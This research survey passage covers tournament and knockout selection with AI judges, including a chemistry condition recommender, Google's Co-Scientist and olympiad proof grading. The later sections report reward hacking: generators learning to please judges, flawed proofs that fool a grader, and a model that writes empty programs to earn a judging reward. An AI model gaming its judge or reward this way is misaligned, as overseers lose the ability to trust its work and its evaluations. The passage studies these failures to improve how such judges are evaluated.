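*From What to Why* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ran the largest knockout in these trials, as part of a system that recommends a catalyst, solvents and reagents for a chemical reaction. The system collects conditions from similar reactions in a database and varies them by swapping one or two ingredients, so its candidates aren't sampled answers. The knockout then reduces up to 5,000 combinations to 50.

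Four AI agents judge each match. One considers the whole combination, and the others specialise in catalysts, solvents and reagents. They look up evidence, discuss the pair and vote. The knockout takes 4,950 matches and 19,800 votes, and each vote may require several model calls.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the knockout by replacing it with a single round of scoring that picked the top 50. They judged the system's first choice by its chemical similarity to the recorded answer.

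| Ingredient | Similarity with scoring | Similarity with the knockout |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | 74.1% | 78.1% |
| First solvent | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| Second solvent | 72.8% | 76.3% |
| First reagent | 84.2% | 88.3% |
| Second reagent | 71.4% | 73.6% |

The knockout added 3.5 percentage points on average. Replacing the panel's discussion with a single agent lowered performance by about 19 points, so the quality of the judgments mattered much more than how the system combined them.

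This test is also easier to pass than a search for the single best answer, because a database of real reactions contains many similar conditions and close answers also earn credit under the similarity measure. A candidate has to win six or seven rounds to reach the last 50, so with 80% accuracy per match, the best of the 5,000 would get there only 21% to 26% of the time.

Other systems shorten the list before comparisons begin. *Tournament on Path* (2026) describes a program that answers questions by following links in a large database of facts. Each step can produce hundreds of candidates. A filter that needs less computation than the AI judge removes most of them, and the judge then sorts the rest by pairwise comparison, stopping once it has enough of the best ones. An earlier version scored candidates separately, and its judge often gave very different candidates the same score.

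### Tournaments of research hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes research hypotheses, is probably the best-known working system that ranks its own outputs by tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how its AI agents write hypotheses, compare them in pairs and use the results to write better ones. The system ranks the hypotheses by Elo rating, a method from chess in which the winner of each match takes points from the loser, and takes more for beating a highly rated opponent.

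For 203 research goals, Gottweis and colleagues divided each run into ten equal periods and compared the ratings of the hypotheses from each period. The best rating and the average of the top ten both kept rising, with no sign of levelling off.

The ratings come from AI judges and, as Gottweis and colleagues point out, are not based on an independent ground truth. This matters more than in an ordinary knockout because the system uses feedback from the tournament to rewrite its hypotheses. Ratings could rise because the hypotheses are getting better or because the system is learning to produce what its judges rate highly.

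A small test with human experts gives only weak support for the first explanation. For 11 goals, experts ranked Co-Scientist's outputs against those of three ordinary models. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but four equally good systems would each average 2.5.

The laboratory results are more impressive. Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs as new treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Cancer specialists chose five drugs from its 30 top-ranked proposals, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells. In a second test, the system proposed drugs with no previous evidence of working against this cancer, and one of the three that the specialists chose also inhibited the cells. The specialists made the final choice in both tests, so the results don't show how much of the success came from the tournament and how much from the specialists.

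### From sixteen answers to ten thousand

None of these trials used Triadic Consensus, and nobody seems to have published a trial that applies it to a model's outputs. Most also had about a thousand times fewer candidates than the city's 10,000 proposals. The table gives estimates of how many judgments each method would need at that size.

| Method | Largest test | Judgments in that test | Judgments for 10,000 candidates |
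|---|---|---|---|
| Five criteria, both orders, knockout | 16 | 150 | 99,990 |
| Coverage and Swiss pairing, three comparisons per answer | 16 | 48 | 30,000 |
| Knockout to 16, then 32 scores each | 256 | 752 | 10,496 |
| Knockout to 50, four agents | 5,000 | 19,800 | 39,800 |

An AI judge can manage these totals, but the same settings may not work as well with more candidates. Six matches per answer are more than enough for 16 answers, because four rounds leave only one unbeaten. With 10,000 answers, about 156 would still be unbeaten after six rounds. A full Swiss tournament would need 14 rounds, or 70,000 comparisons.

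Errors also accumulate with each round. At 87.9% accuracy per match, a single correct answer wins a knockout of eight answers 68% of the time, but a knockout of 10,000 less than 20% of the time. A correct answer is much more likely to win if the number of correct answers grows with the sample. If one answer in eight is correct, 10,000 samples contain about 1,250 correct ones, and by the round-by-round formula for knockouts, one of them is almost certain to win.

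Guan and Du provide some direct evidence by increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 16. The table shows GPT-5.2's results. The last column gives the share of problems on which at least one of the 16 answers was correct, which is the highest accuracy any selection method could achieve.

| Task | Correct with 8 | Correct with 16 | Possible with 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 82.7% | 85.3% | 86.7% |
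| HMMT | 39.8% | 41.9% | 43.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 15.0% | 15.3% | 28.0% |
| Legal chess moves | 70.0% | 72.3% | 81.0% |

On the two competitions, selection was close to perfect. Almost all the remaining errors were on problems that GPT-5.2 never solved in 16 attempts, so more samples could help. On Humanity's Last Exam, the judges picked the correct answer only 55% of the time when the candidates included one, and doubling the number of candidates led to just one more correct answer out of 300 questions.

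### Answers that fool the judge

A larger sample contains more correct answers, but also more wrong ones that look correct. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to mark 48 proofs of two very hard olympiad problems. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven of them, although it was a considerably stronger model than the one that wrote them. Neither taking the majority of five judgments nor providing a reference solution fixed the problem.

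An error rate of 7 in 48, or about 15%, can be too high when correct proofs are rare. Suppose only 1% of a model's proofs are correct, and the judge accepts all of these along with 15% of the flawed ones. Suppose also that it always prefers a proof it accepts to one it rejects, and chooses at random between two it accepts. The winner of a knockout is then a random choice among the accepted proofs, if there are any, most of which are likely to be flawed.

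| Number of proofs | Perfect judge returns a correct proof | Judge that accepts 15% of flawed proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 8 | 8% | 5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 6% |

With the second judge, nearly all the benefit of sampling comes from the first few proofs. After that, flawed proofs that fool the judge increase in number at the same rate as correct ones. If the judge prefers the persuasive flawed proofs, a larger knockout does worse. The 15% figure is rough because it comes from only two problems and from marking proofs one at a time rather than comparing them. Some of the proofs also came from methods that use extra computation to find convincing ones, so ordinary samples might fool GPT-5 less often.

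Judges may be responding to style. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a model to mark proofs and found that it became much better at matching human marks, but hardly any better at recognising solutions with a correct final answer. They suspect that it had learned to notice missing justifications and other signs of a weak proof rather than to check the mathematics. On one set of marked proofs, a crude rule did better than GPT-4.1. It accepted a proof only if the problem did not mention a triangle and the proof contained a dividing line made of three hyphens. The rule worked because models often fail at geometry and some of the stronger models tend to use such lines in their proofs.

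Training a model on its own judge's verdicts can also lead it to exploit the judging reward. Singh and colleagues trained one model both to write programs and to judge them, and rewarded it for accurate judgments. They warn that such a model can start writing empty programs, which earn the judging reward because they are easy to recognise as wrong. They prevented this by training the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program.

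An organiser can limit the damage by checking the winners with something other than the judge. *CytoCoScientist* (2026) describes a system for biological research that uses AI comparisons only to decide what to test first. In each round, a language model compares hypotheses on four criteria, and the system tests the four with the highest Elo ratings against patient data. Before testing, it checks whether the data can answer the question, and it separately reports results that contradict the prediction. A persuasive but false hypothesis can still take one of the four places, but the system doesn't treat it as a finding just because it won the tournament.
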